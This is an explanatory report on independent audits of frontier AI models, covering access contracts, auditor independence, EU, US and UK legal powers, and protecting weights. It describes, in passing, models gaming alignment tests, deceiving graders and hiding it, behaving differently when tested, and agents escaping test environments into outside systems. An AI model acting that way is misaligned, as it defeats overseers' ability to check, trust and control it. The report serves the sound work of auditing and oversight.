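OpenAI wants assessors to test what it calls safety claims. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) defines a safety claim as a specific assertion about a model that can be tested against evidence, along with the conditions and assumptions behind it. Apollo Research, for example, will assess the claim that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions. A defined claim suits an owner because it limits how much access the owner must give. It can also suit an auditor, provided the claim could turn out to be false and the auditor chooses how to test it. METR's terms with OpenAI partly meet these conditions. OpenAI selects the training run and agrees the resources, and METR sets its own priorities within those limits.

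In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts there is much to verify yet, because companies rarely make structured claims about risk that anyone could clearly confirm or refute. Good scores on alignment tests may mean only that training taught the models to game the tests. An auditor may therefore have to draft the claim and ask the owner to endorse it.

The scope can also defeat an audit by replacing the original question with a different one. Transluce's pilot, for example, assesses OpenAI's internal alignment tests. A finding that the tests are well designed would not show that OpenAI's models are honest, but a press release could easily give that impression.

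### Models and checkpoints

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved partway through training. An owner would usually rather give access only to the finished model, because unreleased checkpoints reveal the owner's plans and are worth more to a thief. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why access to the finished model isn't enough. A model may do serious harm inside the company long before release. Many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. And a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Apollo Research adds that tests on the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

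An auditor needs the agreement to identify each checkpoint and define what "access" to it includes. If access covers only sampling, the auditor cannot record activations. The choice of checkpoints also matters because an owner who shares only the first and last may unintentionally leave out important evidence. For example, if a model starts deceiving its graders halfway through training and later learns to hide it, the omitted checkpoints may be the only ones in which the deception is easy to see.

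### Staff approval and duration

OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee before the pilot starts and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Owners have good reason to screen examiners. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its API keys in March. In May they probed its public systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive but treated both incidents as near-misses. Export controls may also require an owner to ask about examiners' nationality.

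An owner with the right to approve team members can block the audit by rejecting the team's only interpretability specialist. The auditor should ask for a closed list of grounds for rejection, a written reason, a short deadline and the right to name a substitute.

A deadline lets the owner plan a release, but the auditor can lose much of the time to setting up accounts and waiting for software. Transluce's six-week pilot starts in early December and has about 30 working days, before subtracting Christmas and New Year. Charnock and colleagues recommend more than 20 for their deepest level of access, so ten days of delays would leave too little time. It's safer to start the period on the day the access works and to extend it by a day for each one lost.

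### Requests for more access

An auditor can rarely list all the access it will need at the start. In the earlier example of the lying assistant, whether the auditor requested a second layer depended on what it found in the first. Transluce can ask for more access during its pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then report what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions.

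The right to report a refusal gives the auditor some leverage, because the owner has to consider how the refusal will look. It is less useful against delay, because an owner who leaves a request unanswered for two weeks uses up a third of a six-week audit without refusing anything. The agreement should therefore set a deadline for replies and treat silence past the deadline as a refusal that the auditor may report.

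### Talking to the owner's staff

Records often leave out why someone made a decision or which test everyone at the company distrusts. For a 2025 review of Anthropic's risk report, METR received internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Written answers leave a record, but interviews are better for discovering questions the auditor hadn't thought to ask. Von Arx told NPR that employees help outsiders find their blind spots.

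The owner wants to stop unrelated secrets from leaking when its employees talk to assessors. OpenAI pre-approves certain employees to speak to Apollo Research. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other employees. This arrangement works for an engineer with a technical explanation, but an employee who thinks a manager hid a bad result is unlikely to come forward if the company will hear about it first.

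Talking to an auditor can be risky for employees even when their company works with that auditor, and they have more to lose than the auditor does. OpenAI dismissed three researchers it accused of sharing confidential information with METR. The researchers deny the accusation. The access agreement binds the owner and the auditor, but each employee is still bound by a separate employment contract. US trade secret law protects people who report a suspected crime in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but a private evaluator is normally neither.

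The auditor should therefore ask the owner to send its staff a written notice that lists who may speak and on which subjects, and confirms that the company will treat good-faith answers on those subjects as authorised. The owner should also promise not to punish anyone for giving such answers. An employee asked about any other subject should get legal advice before answering, and the auditor should explain this at the start of the interview.

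### Payment

Under Transluce's arrangement, none of OpenAI's money goes to Transluce's staff, but Transluce doesn't have to pay for computing. METR also says AI companies have given it access and tokens, which let it use their models for free. METR can afford to work without charging a fee because it has other funding, including about $71 million in commitments raised in the six months to August 2026. A university group without such backing might have to charge a fee or decline the work.

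More than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations signed the September open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It says that evaluators should accept no payment or reward that depends on their findings and have no other significant business with the company. A fixed fee, due whatever the result, would meet the first condition. An owner who provides free computing can end an experiment without refusing anything, by setting the allowance too low, so the agreement should state the amount.

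Other proposals would stop owners from paying their auditors directly, though neither of the two described here helps someone who has to sign an agreement this year. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that frontier companies pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would help to start. This would make an auditor less dependent on any one owner, though the industry would still be paying. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects to companies also choosing their own assessors, and proposes an independent body to handle both accreditation and funding.

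### Conflicts of interest and the AEF-1 standard

Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. OpenAI's protocols cover the disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods. An owner also has to worry that an auditor will join a competitor and take the owner's secrets along, while readers of the audit worry that the auditor hopes to work for the owner. The two sides can be close, as with Goodfire, which turned down OpenAI after OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz relays.

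The nearest thing to a common standard is AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, published it with a checklist in December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance*. Auditors can use it to disclose the conditions they worked under. The conditions on independence include employment ties with the company and any ownership of the auditor by the company's competitors. The only test for access is whether it was "sufficient". Transluce will use AEF-1 to document its OpenAI pilot. Because Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, it will be measuring itself against a standard that its own network wrote.

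Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds many gaps in the independence checks, which miss recent employment, past consulting and pending job offers. An auditor must disclose that a competitor owns part of it, but AEF-1 does not expressly forbid the competitor to control it. Donors may have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Bak-Coleman imagines a man who gives his sister his shares in an AI company and leaves the company to found an evaluator. Their father, who was asked to invest in the company, funds the evaluator through a charity. During the evaluation, the sister offers her brother a job at four times his current salary.

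The example is exaggerated, but milder versions are common in a small field. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to step aside. Applying that rule to white-box audits would exclude many of the few people who can do them, so fuller disclosure is probably the best that most audits can manage for now. An auditor can go beyond AEF-1 by declaring jobs and consulting from the past few years, relatives' shareholdings, major donors' stakes and any job offer received during the audit.

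Bak-Coleman also objects that an auditor who wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient, and disclosure does little to address this. Transluce faces this pressure because OpenAI has not yet finalised the larger assessment planned for 2027. The Forum's letter calls on companies to embed several organisations and let them say where their conclusions differ, which helps if one of them can afford to lose the next contract.

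### Disputes and termination

If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access, it first raises the issue with its contact there, and can then appeal to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also go directly to the committee. The committee is independent of the managers who run the project, but it is still part of the organisation being audited. An auditor with more bargaining power could ask for an outside arbitrator who must decide within a few days, since a ruling made after the audit ends would be of little use.

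An owner needs to be able to cut off access immediately if someone steals an auditor's password, but it does not need the right to end the whole audit whenever it likes. That right is dangerous because the owner could use it just before an unwelcome finding. Gyges makes this objection to METR's arrangement with Anthropic, arguing that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. The comparison with bank regulation fails here because a bank cannot dismiss its regulator.

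A contract can narrow this gap by separating suspension from termination. The owner could suspend access for listed reasons, such as a security breach, but would have to restore it after dealing with the problem. If the agreement ended early, the auditor would keep the right to say who ended it and to report on the work already done.

### A model scope clause

The draft below is for a six-week white-box audit by four people. It returns to the question of whether an assistant lies.

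> **Scope of the audit.** The Auditor will test whether the Model, under pressure, gives false answers to questions that it answers correctly in a neutral setting, and whether its activations reveal when it does so. "The Model" means the version whose file hashes appear in Schedule 1, which the Owner confirms its customers use. The Auditor may also examine the three training checkpoints in Schedule 1. The four people in Schedule 2 will do the work. The Owner may reject a replacement only for reasons of security, confidentiality or conflict of interest, and must explain its decision in writing within three business days. On the Owner's systems, the Auditor may run prompts of its choice on the Model and the checkpoints, record token probabilities and the activations of any layer, and compute gradients, but may not copy or change the weights. The Owner will provide the computing time in Schedule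 3 free of charge. Access lasts for 30 business days from the first day on which all these operations and the computing time are available, and the Owner will add a day for each day on which any of them is not. The Owner will answer requests for more access in writing, with reasons, within three business days. The Auditor may disclose that it made a request and that the Owner refused it or did not answer.

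Paragraph 4 describes what Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access, but leaves out fine-tuning. This question doesn't require fine-tuning, and asking for it would give the owner another reason to object. The paragraph includes gradients because the auditor can use them to search for prompts that produce false answers. An auditor who also wants to alter activations while the model runs, as one of the *AuditBench* tools did, should add explicit permission to do so. Payment, staff interviews, disputes and publication need separate clauses.

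## When the law can compel an owner to give access

A regulator with a legal power to demand access can use it even if the owner refuses to sign a clause like that one. The EU has had such a power over general-purpose AI models since August 2026, and its detailed rules expressly mention weights. US agencies can demand documents and testimony, while the UK's testing institute depends on owners agreeing to give it access. These powers help an independent auditor only if the regulator appoints the auditor or acts on the auditor's evidence.

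### Information requests and evaluations under the AI Act

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, and for the systems that companies build on them. The European Commission supervises the models through its AI Office. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have extra duties, and the Act presumes a model has that risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

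The Commission usually starts by requesting documents under Article 91. It may ask for the documentation that the Act requires owners to keep, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. In each request, it must state the legal basis, the purpose, the information it wants, the deadline and the fines for misleading answers. The Act's scientific panel of independent experts can ask the Commission to send a request. An owner might have to hand over test reports, but Article 91 doesn't let anyone run the model.

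Article 92 does. It allows the AI Office to evaluate a model, after consulting a board of member states' representatives, for either of two reasons:

- to check whether the owner complies with the Act, if the information from Article 91 is insufficient
- to investigate systemic risks across the EU, "in particular" after a formal alert from the scientific panel

The AI Office therefore has to request documents first when it is checking compliance, but not when it is investigating a systemic risk. The words "in particular" in the AI Act suggest that the Office can investigate a risk without first receiving an alert, although Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes this power as following one.

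For either purpose, the Commission may request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The Act doesn't mention weights at this point. The Commission added them in July 2026 in Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, which took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Under this regulation, the Commission can ask for:

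- the weights and the source code
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while someone is using the model
- every level of access that the owner's employees have

Inspecting and changing the state of a running system seems to include recording and altering activations. The list is open-ended, so the Commission could probably ask for gradients or fine-tuning too. In principle, its experts could see more than any of the evaluators embedded at OpenAI in autumn 2026.

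An owner could object that an implementing regulation may only fill in the details of the Act, and that the Act mentions source code but not weights. The Commission could reply that the word "including" makes source code an example, and that weights matter more than source code for evaluating a model. The Commission seems to have the better argument, but no court has ruled on the question.

The regulation also limits how the Commission can demand access. Each demand must be a formal decision that specifies the tools, components, conditions and deadline, and the access must suit the evaluation's objectives. If querying the model could answer the question, the owner could challenge a demand for its weights.

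### The Commission's outside experts

The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation. It may choose members of the scientific panel directly, select people who answered an open call, or use the EU's procurement procedure. It can also keep a list of applicants from an open call and appoint from it later without another selection, so auditors who want this work have reason to watch for the calls.

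Experts must be independent of AI companies. The Commission has to consider any shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contracts the expert has had with the model's owner or another provider over at least the previous 12 months. A contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert, but the Commission would have to weigh OpenAI's agreements with its four embedded assessors before appointing any of them, even to examine another company's model. This may make some of the people with the most experience of working inside frontier companies the hardest to appoint.

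### What the owner can contest

Neither Article 91 nor Article 92 lets an owner refuse because the material is a trade secret. The owner can object that an expert lacks independence or expertise, but the Commission may dismiss the expert on that ground only if the objection proves this "manifestly and unequivocally". The owner can also ask for more time, but only before the deadline.

An owner who thinks the Commission has asked for too much can challenge the decision in the EU courts. The decision stays in force during the case unless a court suspends it, so the owner may have to give access before the court rules. This matters more for weights than for most evidence, because the examiner will still know what they learned from the weights even if the owner later wins.

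Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the owner its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. The owner can see the Commission's file, with other companies' secrets removed. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

### The maximum fine for refusing access

Article 101 allows the Commission to fine an owner who intentionally or negligently fails to give access for an evaluation. The limit is 3% of the owner's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For an owner with a turnover of €20 billion:

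- 3% of €20 billion = 0.03 × €20,000 million = €600 million
- €600 million is more than €15 million, so the maximum fine is **€600 million**

The €15 million figure applies only to owners with a turnover below €500 million. Fines must also be proportionate, so an owner who gave full access a week late would probably pay far less than the maximum.

Article 93 also lets the Commission request that an owner comply with the Act, restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. These powers matter because a rich owner might decide to pay €600 million to keep its weights private. The Commission can also request measures to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised a serious and well-supported concern. If the owner offers suitable commitments during a structured dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

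The implementing regulation also allows the Commission to take urgent interim measures before formal proceedings start, including keeping a model off the market. To do so, the Commission needs preliminary evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

### High-risk systems and the Digital Omnibus

National market surveillance authorities supervise most high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applications or assess creditworthiness. Under Article 74, they can get full access to the documentation and the training, validation and testing data, as far as their work requires it. Source code is harder to get. Article 74(13) requires a reasoned request and two conditions:

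- the authority needs the source code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems
- the authority has exhausted tests and checks based on the owner's data and documentation, or they have proved insufficient

It is unclear whether "source code" here includes weights, and no regulation equivalent to the Commission's settles the question. To get the weights, an authority would also have to explain why testing the running system was not enough.

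The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act, has made this power largely theoretical for now, because an authority can hardly claim to need source code to check requirements that don't yet apply. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reported in July that the amendments were in force and that they delayed many of the duties for high-risk systems. Stand-alone systems now have until 2 December 2027 (European Parliament, *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading*, 2026), and systems built into regulated products have until 2 August 2028 (高, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, 2026).

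The Omnibus also strengthened the AI Office. Under the amended Article 75, the AI Office alone supervises most systems whose developer also made the underlying model. ChatGPT is one example. The Office also supervises AI systems that form part of very large online platforms and search engines. Other authorities still supervise systems in regulated products, so the AI Office would not usually supervise an AI medical device.

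The new Article 75a lets the AI Office order the operator of a system it supervises to give access to the system, explain it and keep relevant data. Officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy records and question staff, with police help if someone obstructs them. They cannot enter a data centre in Texas, although they could order the company that runs it to provide access from there. The AI Office may also appoint outside auditors for this work.

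If a national authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system without information about the model inside it, the authority can also ask the AI Office, which must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days. This could help a regulator examining a hospital's AI system, but it gives the hospital no right to see the vendor's model.

### Confidentiality

Article 78 requires everyone who applies the Act to protect trade secrets and intellectual property, including source code. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, must secure it properly, and must delete it once they no longer need it for the purpose they gave. The implementing regulation extends these duties to the Commission's outside experts and requires the Commission to assess their security arrangements before appointing them.

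An expert who learns how a closed model works therefore can't publish the details or use them in their own research. But Article 78 lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if a confidentiality agreement protects it adequately.

### What the EU has used so far

Before its powers over general-purpose models took effect, the European Commission said it would continue to rely first on technical discussions with owners and might use its powers if those discussions were not enough.

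The AI Office soon sent formal requests for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first ones to 24 August. This is probably more reliable than the date of 1 September given in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026), because Mätzler's firm represents owners in dealings with the AI Office. Mills reports that more than 30 companies received requests, covering safety, security and copyright.

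The AI Office then turned to the summer's security incidents, in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments and into other organisations' systems. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) was the first to report the inquiry, in October. Yicai's *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (2026) reports that the AI Office asked both companies for more information. In *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*, Faisal (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could begin in December 2026 or January 2027.

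| Power | In force? | Known use by 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 91: request information about a general-purpose model | Since 2 August 2026 | Requests to more than 30 companies |
| Article 92: evaluate the model, with access to its internals | Since 2 August 2026; detailed rules since 10 August | None announced |
| Article 93: request fixes, restrictions or a recall | Since 2 August 2026 | None announced |
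| Article 101: impose fines | Since 2 August 2026 | None; formal cases reportedly in preparation |
| Article 74(13): obtain the source code of a high-risk system | On paper, but the requirements it serves start in December 2027 or August 2028 | None announced |
| Article 75a: inspect premises and order access to AI systems | Since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert | None announced |

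*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, raised the possibility of recalling models "in extreme cases". The Commission may first have to show that the Act applies to what happened. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches.

One difficulty is that the Act excludes research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market, and the agents escaped during tests. The Commission can argue that at least one of the models was already on sale, if it was, or that an owner's duty to manage systemic risks covers the model's whole life. The outcome will matter to anyone who hopes to use Article 92 to examine unreleased checkpoints.

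### The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

Owners of models with systemic risk must evaluate them. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code on how to meet this and other duties. Owners who sign its safety and security chapter promise to give outside evaluators sufficient access, information, time and resources. This is the closest EU law comes to a general commitment to give independent auditors access.

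The code says that evaluation teams should have, as appropriate, the model's activations, gradients, token scores and written reasoning, as well as a version with the fewest safeguards. It gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations. It also tells owners to consider the security risks of giving access, so an owner can argue that internals are not "appropriate" for a particular evaluation.

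Outside evaluation is the default, with two exceptions. An owner can skip it if the model is similar to, and at least as safe as, one that has already been through the process. An owner can also skip it after searching early for qualified evaluators, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and finding none. The owner must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it assesses the risk. Few people can do this work, so owners who set their standards for evaluators too high could routinely avoid outside evaluation under the second exception.

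The code also contains a safe harbour. After a model's release, owners who signed it should give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable versions and those with the fewest safeguards. They promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against these evaluators for testing the model or publishing what they find. The evaluators must not:

- deliberately disrupt the service without permission
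- deliberately misuse confidential user data
- use their access in ways that seriously endanger public safety
- use their findings to threaten anyone

Evaluators must also follow the owner's disclosure procedure, which normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days. This protection goes further than the usual security policy because it covers any finding about systemic risk. But it applies only to evaluators the owner has accepted, so a researcher whose application failed can't rely on it.

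Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the 26 companies that had signed by August 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and no leading Chinese developer was on the list. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does.

The AI Office can weigh a broken promise when it judges whether an owner has complied, and Article 101 requires it to consider commitments under the code when setting a fine. An evaluator with no contract probably can't sue to enforce the code, so it would do better to send the AI Office the refused request and the owner's reasons. The office has opened complaint and whistleblower channels, and a company that builds a product on someone else's model has a separate right to complain about the model's owner.

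### Why the Digital Services Act doesn't reach weights

The EU's Digital Services Act places its heaviest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 40 lets a national regulator require one of these companies to give data to a researcher the regulator has vetted. The researcher must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and use it to study systemic risks in the EU or ways of reducing them. The detailed rules for this access have applied since October 2025.

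A vetted researcher could request data on how often a platform's recommendation system showed teenagers posts about self-harm. That data might reveal a harmful pattern without any access to the underlying model. Article 40 gives researchers access to data, and the examples in the detailed rules are records of what happened on the service, such as interactions and recommendations. A request for the model's weights would require a much broader reading of the article, and the platform could object that disclosing them would expose trade secrets or create a serious security weakness.

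The Commission has stronger powers under the same Act. It can order a platform to give access to its databases and algorithms and to explain them, and it can appoint experts to help. Researchers can't use those powers themselves.

### US state laws and federal bills

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks that describes how they use outside assessors. When they release a new model, they must also report how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer could apparently comply by reporting that none were involved. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

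SB 53 therefore requires owners to disclose whether they had an audit, but not to have one. An earlier draft would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, and California's governor vetoed a 2024 bill, SB 1047, that would have required them sooner. SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities or to people inside the company with power to investigate. That protection doesn't cover telling a private auditor, so the staff interviews described earlier still need the owner's written permission.

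New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, after amendments, closely resembles SB 53. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee these developers. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill originally required annual outside audits, but the legislature removed that requirement too.

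Neither law gives an auditor a right to enter a company or read a model's weights, but both can help in a negotiation. If an owner's published framework says the owner gives outside assessors deep access, an auditor can ask for that access, and an owner who never provides it may have made a false statement.

Two federal bills would go further. One, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to supply code, training data and weights on request, and couldn't deploy a system without taking part. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day. The bill would give a clearer power to obtain weights than Article 92 does, but only to the government and its testers.

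Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act in September 2026. According to Mills, it would set up a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. Both bills will lapse unless they become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

### Federal Trade Commission demands

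The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can already compel AI companies to hand over evidence. It enforces the US ban on unfair or deceptive business practices and can investigate such practices with a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena. A demand can require documents, objects, written answers and sworn testimony. For example, if a company advertises that its assistant never stores users' conversations, the FTC can demand records that would show whether this is true.

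The company usually has 20 days to ask the FTC to narrow or withdraw the demand. If the company still refuses to comply, the FTC must ask a federal court to enforce the demand. The court will generally do so if the material is reasonably relevant to a lawful investigation and the demand is not too vague or burdensome. The company normally cannot refuse on the grounds that the material is a trade secret, but the FTC must keep the material confidential.

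Whether the FTC can demand a model's weights is untested. The statute covers electronic files and other stored data, which seems to include a file of weights. The FTC would have to explain why it needed the weights to investigate a suspected deception. It would also need suitable hardware and people to run the model, because a demand for documents doesn't include a right to log in to the owner's servers and experiment.

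The FTC sent demands to Anthropic and OpenAI on 14 October 2026 (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*; see also CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). In each demand, which was more than 50 pages long, the FTC asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). This is outside-the-box material, and the published accounts don't mention weights or activations.

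The FTC next demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, as Curi reported on 26 October in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. The agency also planned to send demands to other AI organisations, according to Bot Mutiny. An outside evaluator could receive one, since its notes and test results may be relevant evidence. A confidentiality agreement with the owner wouldn't excuse the evaluator from answering, so the agreement should specify what happens if an authority demands the evaluator's records.

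FTC investigations often end in a settlement, which can create a new right of access. Under its 2019 settlement with the FTC, Facebook had to let an independent assessor review its privacy programme every two years. The FTC could seek a similar term requiring an AI company to let an assessor examine its models. Private litigants have to ask a court to order an inspection.

### The UK's AI Security Institute

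The UK's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, probably has more experience of testing frontier models than any other government body, but no statute gives it a right to examine them. It gets access through agreements with companies. At the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, several of these companies accepted the principle of government testing before release.

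Voluntary access can be extensive. In 2025, for example, OpenAI gave the institute unpublished details of its safeguards and versions of its models without the usual refusals. But the owner decides which model to share, when to share it and whether to include internals. If the owner refuses, the institute cannot order it to give access or threaten it with a fine.

Some UK regulators have compulsory powers within their own fields. The Information Commissioner can require a company to let officials inspect how it processes personal data and, since 2025, can also require a report from an approved expert. Ofcom, which enforces the Online Safety Act, can require a regulated service to demonstrate its algorithms. Either regulator's powers might apply to an AI model in some cases. Neither would help the institute test whether a model can assist with a biological weapon, because that question doesn't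 concern personal data or online platforms.

In its 2024 election manifesto, Labour promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models. In November 2024, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the government would turn the companies' voluntary testing agreements into legal obligations and make the institute more independent. No such law has followed. It would have bound companies only to what they had already agreed, which did not include a general right to read weights.

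Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, proposed a broader duty in a private member's bill that he reintroduced in March 2025. It would have created an AI Authority and required businesses that develop, deploy or use AI to let auditors accredited by the authority examine their "processes and systems". Unusually, it would have given independent auditors access as well as officials. It would also have applied to businesses as small as a corner shop with a chatbot, which is one reason it would have needed substantial revision. Private members' bills rarely pass without government support.

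### Should access be compulsory?

The main argument for compulsion is that an owner with something to hide can refuse a voluntary audit, or agree to one and then choose a narrow question, a late date or a friendly auditor. Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, reportedly complained that the EU had learned of the attack on Hugging Face from a company's blog post. A legal duty would also help owners who want to cooperate, because their competitors would have to open their models too. And an examiner appointed by a regulator has less reason to please the owner in the hope of another contract.

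Owners worry first about secrecy. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes how the Act sends sensitive information to narrower audiences under a duty of confidentiality. This is a reasonable compromise, but the duty can't undo a leak. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warns that companies may also obstruct oversight by claiming that basic facts about how a system works are proprietary. A regulator can respond by requiring the owner to justify each claim separately, as the Commission can under its regulation for documents in formal proceedings.

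The security objection is stronger, because every new person or machine with access to the weights gives thieves another target. The Commission's regulation also lets it make an owner switch off any logging that could track what the examiners do. This keeps the owner from learning the test questions, but it may also keep the owner from noticing that someone has stolen an examiner's password. Having a third party keep the logs until the evaluation ends would reduce both risks. The Commission could also limit its examiners to de facto white-box access on the owner's hardware, which nothing in the regulation prevents.

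Regulators may also lack the staff to use their powers well. The EU unit responsible for evaluating these models had 36 staff shortly before its powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A few weeks later, it had answers from more than 30 companies to read. 高 reports that by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission their point of contact for market surveillance, although the deadline was August 2025. An inexperienced regulator could also make poor use of the evidence it obtained, as the automated investigator in *AuditBench* often did.

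Understaffing is a good reason for regulators to begin with a few important evaluations and hire outside experts for them, but a weaker reason to deny them the power to compel access. Without that power, they would have to negotiate for access after a serious incident, when the owner has the most to lose by agreeing.

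## Protecting the weights during the analysis

An owner who opens a model to an auditor, by agreement or by order, still has to protect the weights from theft. Nobody can recall a stolen copy, and a thief can fine-tune it to remove its safeguards. Auditors also want to prevent theft, because a theft through one audit would give other owners a good reason to refuse the next.

### The risks of reading and changing a model

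The RUSI paper by Hurel and colleagues maps the risks of giving outsiders access to a closed model. RUSI held three online workshops between October and December 2025 and drew on 39 experts from AI companies, evaluators, government and the security industry. Google, which supported the project, owns closed models and so has an interest in how seriously people take these risks. Supporters of wider access also took part, including Kevin Klyman, one of the researchers behind the safe harbour proposal.

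The paper sets out seven categories of risk:

- **Model theft:** someone obtains a working copy, by taking the weights or by training an imitation on the model's answers.
- **Capability reconstruction:** someone learns enough about the training methods to build a similar model.
- **Model manipulation:** someone alters the model, for example by adding a backdoor.
- **Jailbreak or safety bypass:** someone gets round the safeguards without changing the model.
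- **Accidental exposure:** sensitive material leaks through a mistake.
- **Credential compromise:** someone steals an auditor's login.
- **Access persistence:** an account still works after the audit has ended, and someone exploits it.

It treats weaponisation (using the model to do real harm) as a possible outcome of the other risks. A matrix rates how much each kind of access contributes to each risk. "High" means the access is a main route to the harm, "medium" means it helps substantially, and "low" means it helps only indirectly.

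| Risk | Querying the model | Reading its internals | Changing its internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Medium | High | Medium |
| Capability reconstruction | Low | Medium | Not applicable |
| Model manipulation | Not applicable | Not applicable | High |
| Jailbreak or safety bypass | High | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium |
| Credential compromise | Medium | Medium | Medium |
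| Access persistence | Medium | Not applicable | High |
| Weaponisation | Medium | Medium | High |

Hurel and colleagues conclude that permission to change a model carries the most risk overall, which supports leaving fine-tuning out of the draft scope clause.

The ratings for reading are harder to use, because the matrix puts weights and activations in the same category. Theft gets a high rating because someone might copy the weights, but one layer of activations on 500 prompts reveals far less. An owner who cites the matrix to refuse a request for activations is relying on a rating that mostly reflects the risk of giving access to weights. The matrix also doesn't apply access persistence to reading, which is odd because a forgotten account that can still read the weights seems at least as dangerous as one that can only send queries.

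The paper calls its ratings indicative, and few of its examples come from audits. The examples include a former Google employee whom US prosecutors charged with stealing trade secrets, and a chatbot that criminals built on an open model. The closest example to an audit is the leak of the first Llama model, which Meta had shared with approved researchers. The matrix is useful as a checklist, but it doesn't show how often auditors leak anything.

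### Who is responsible for the controls

Hurel and colleagues also list controls for most of these risks and say who should carry them out. The owner is responsible for all the technical controls, such as environments that don't allow exports, hardware security keys and logins that expire automatically. The owner and auditor share responsibility for all the contractual controls, including duties to destroy data and report breaches, and nearly all the procedural ones, such as staff screening and security training.

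No duty belongs to the auditor alone. This makes some sense because the owner runs the systems, but shared duties are easy to neglect. For example, each side might assume that the other will check for dormant accounts. A contract should name one person for each shared task.

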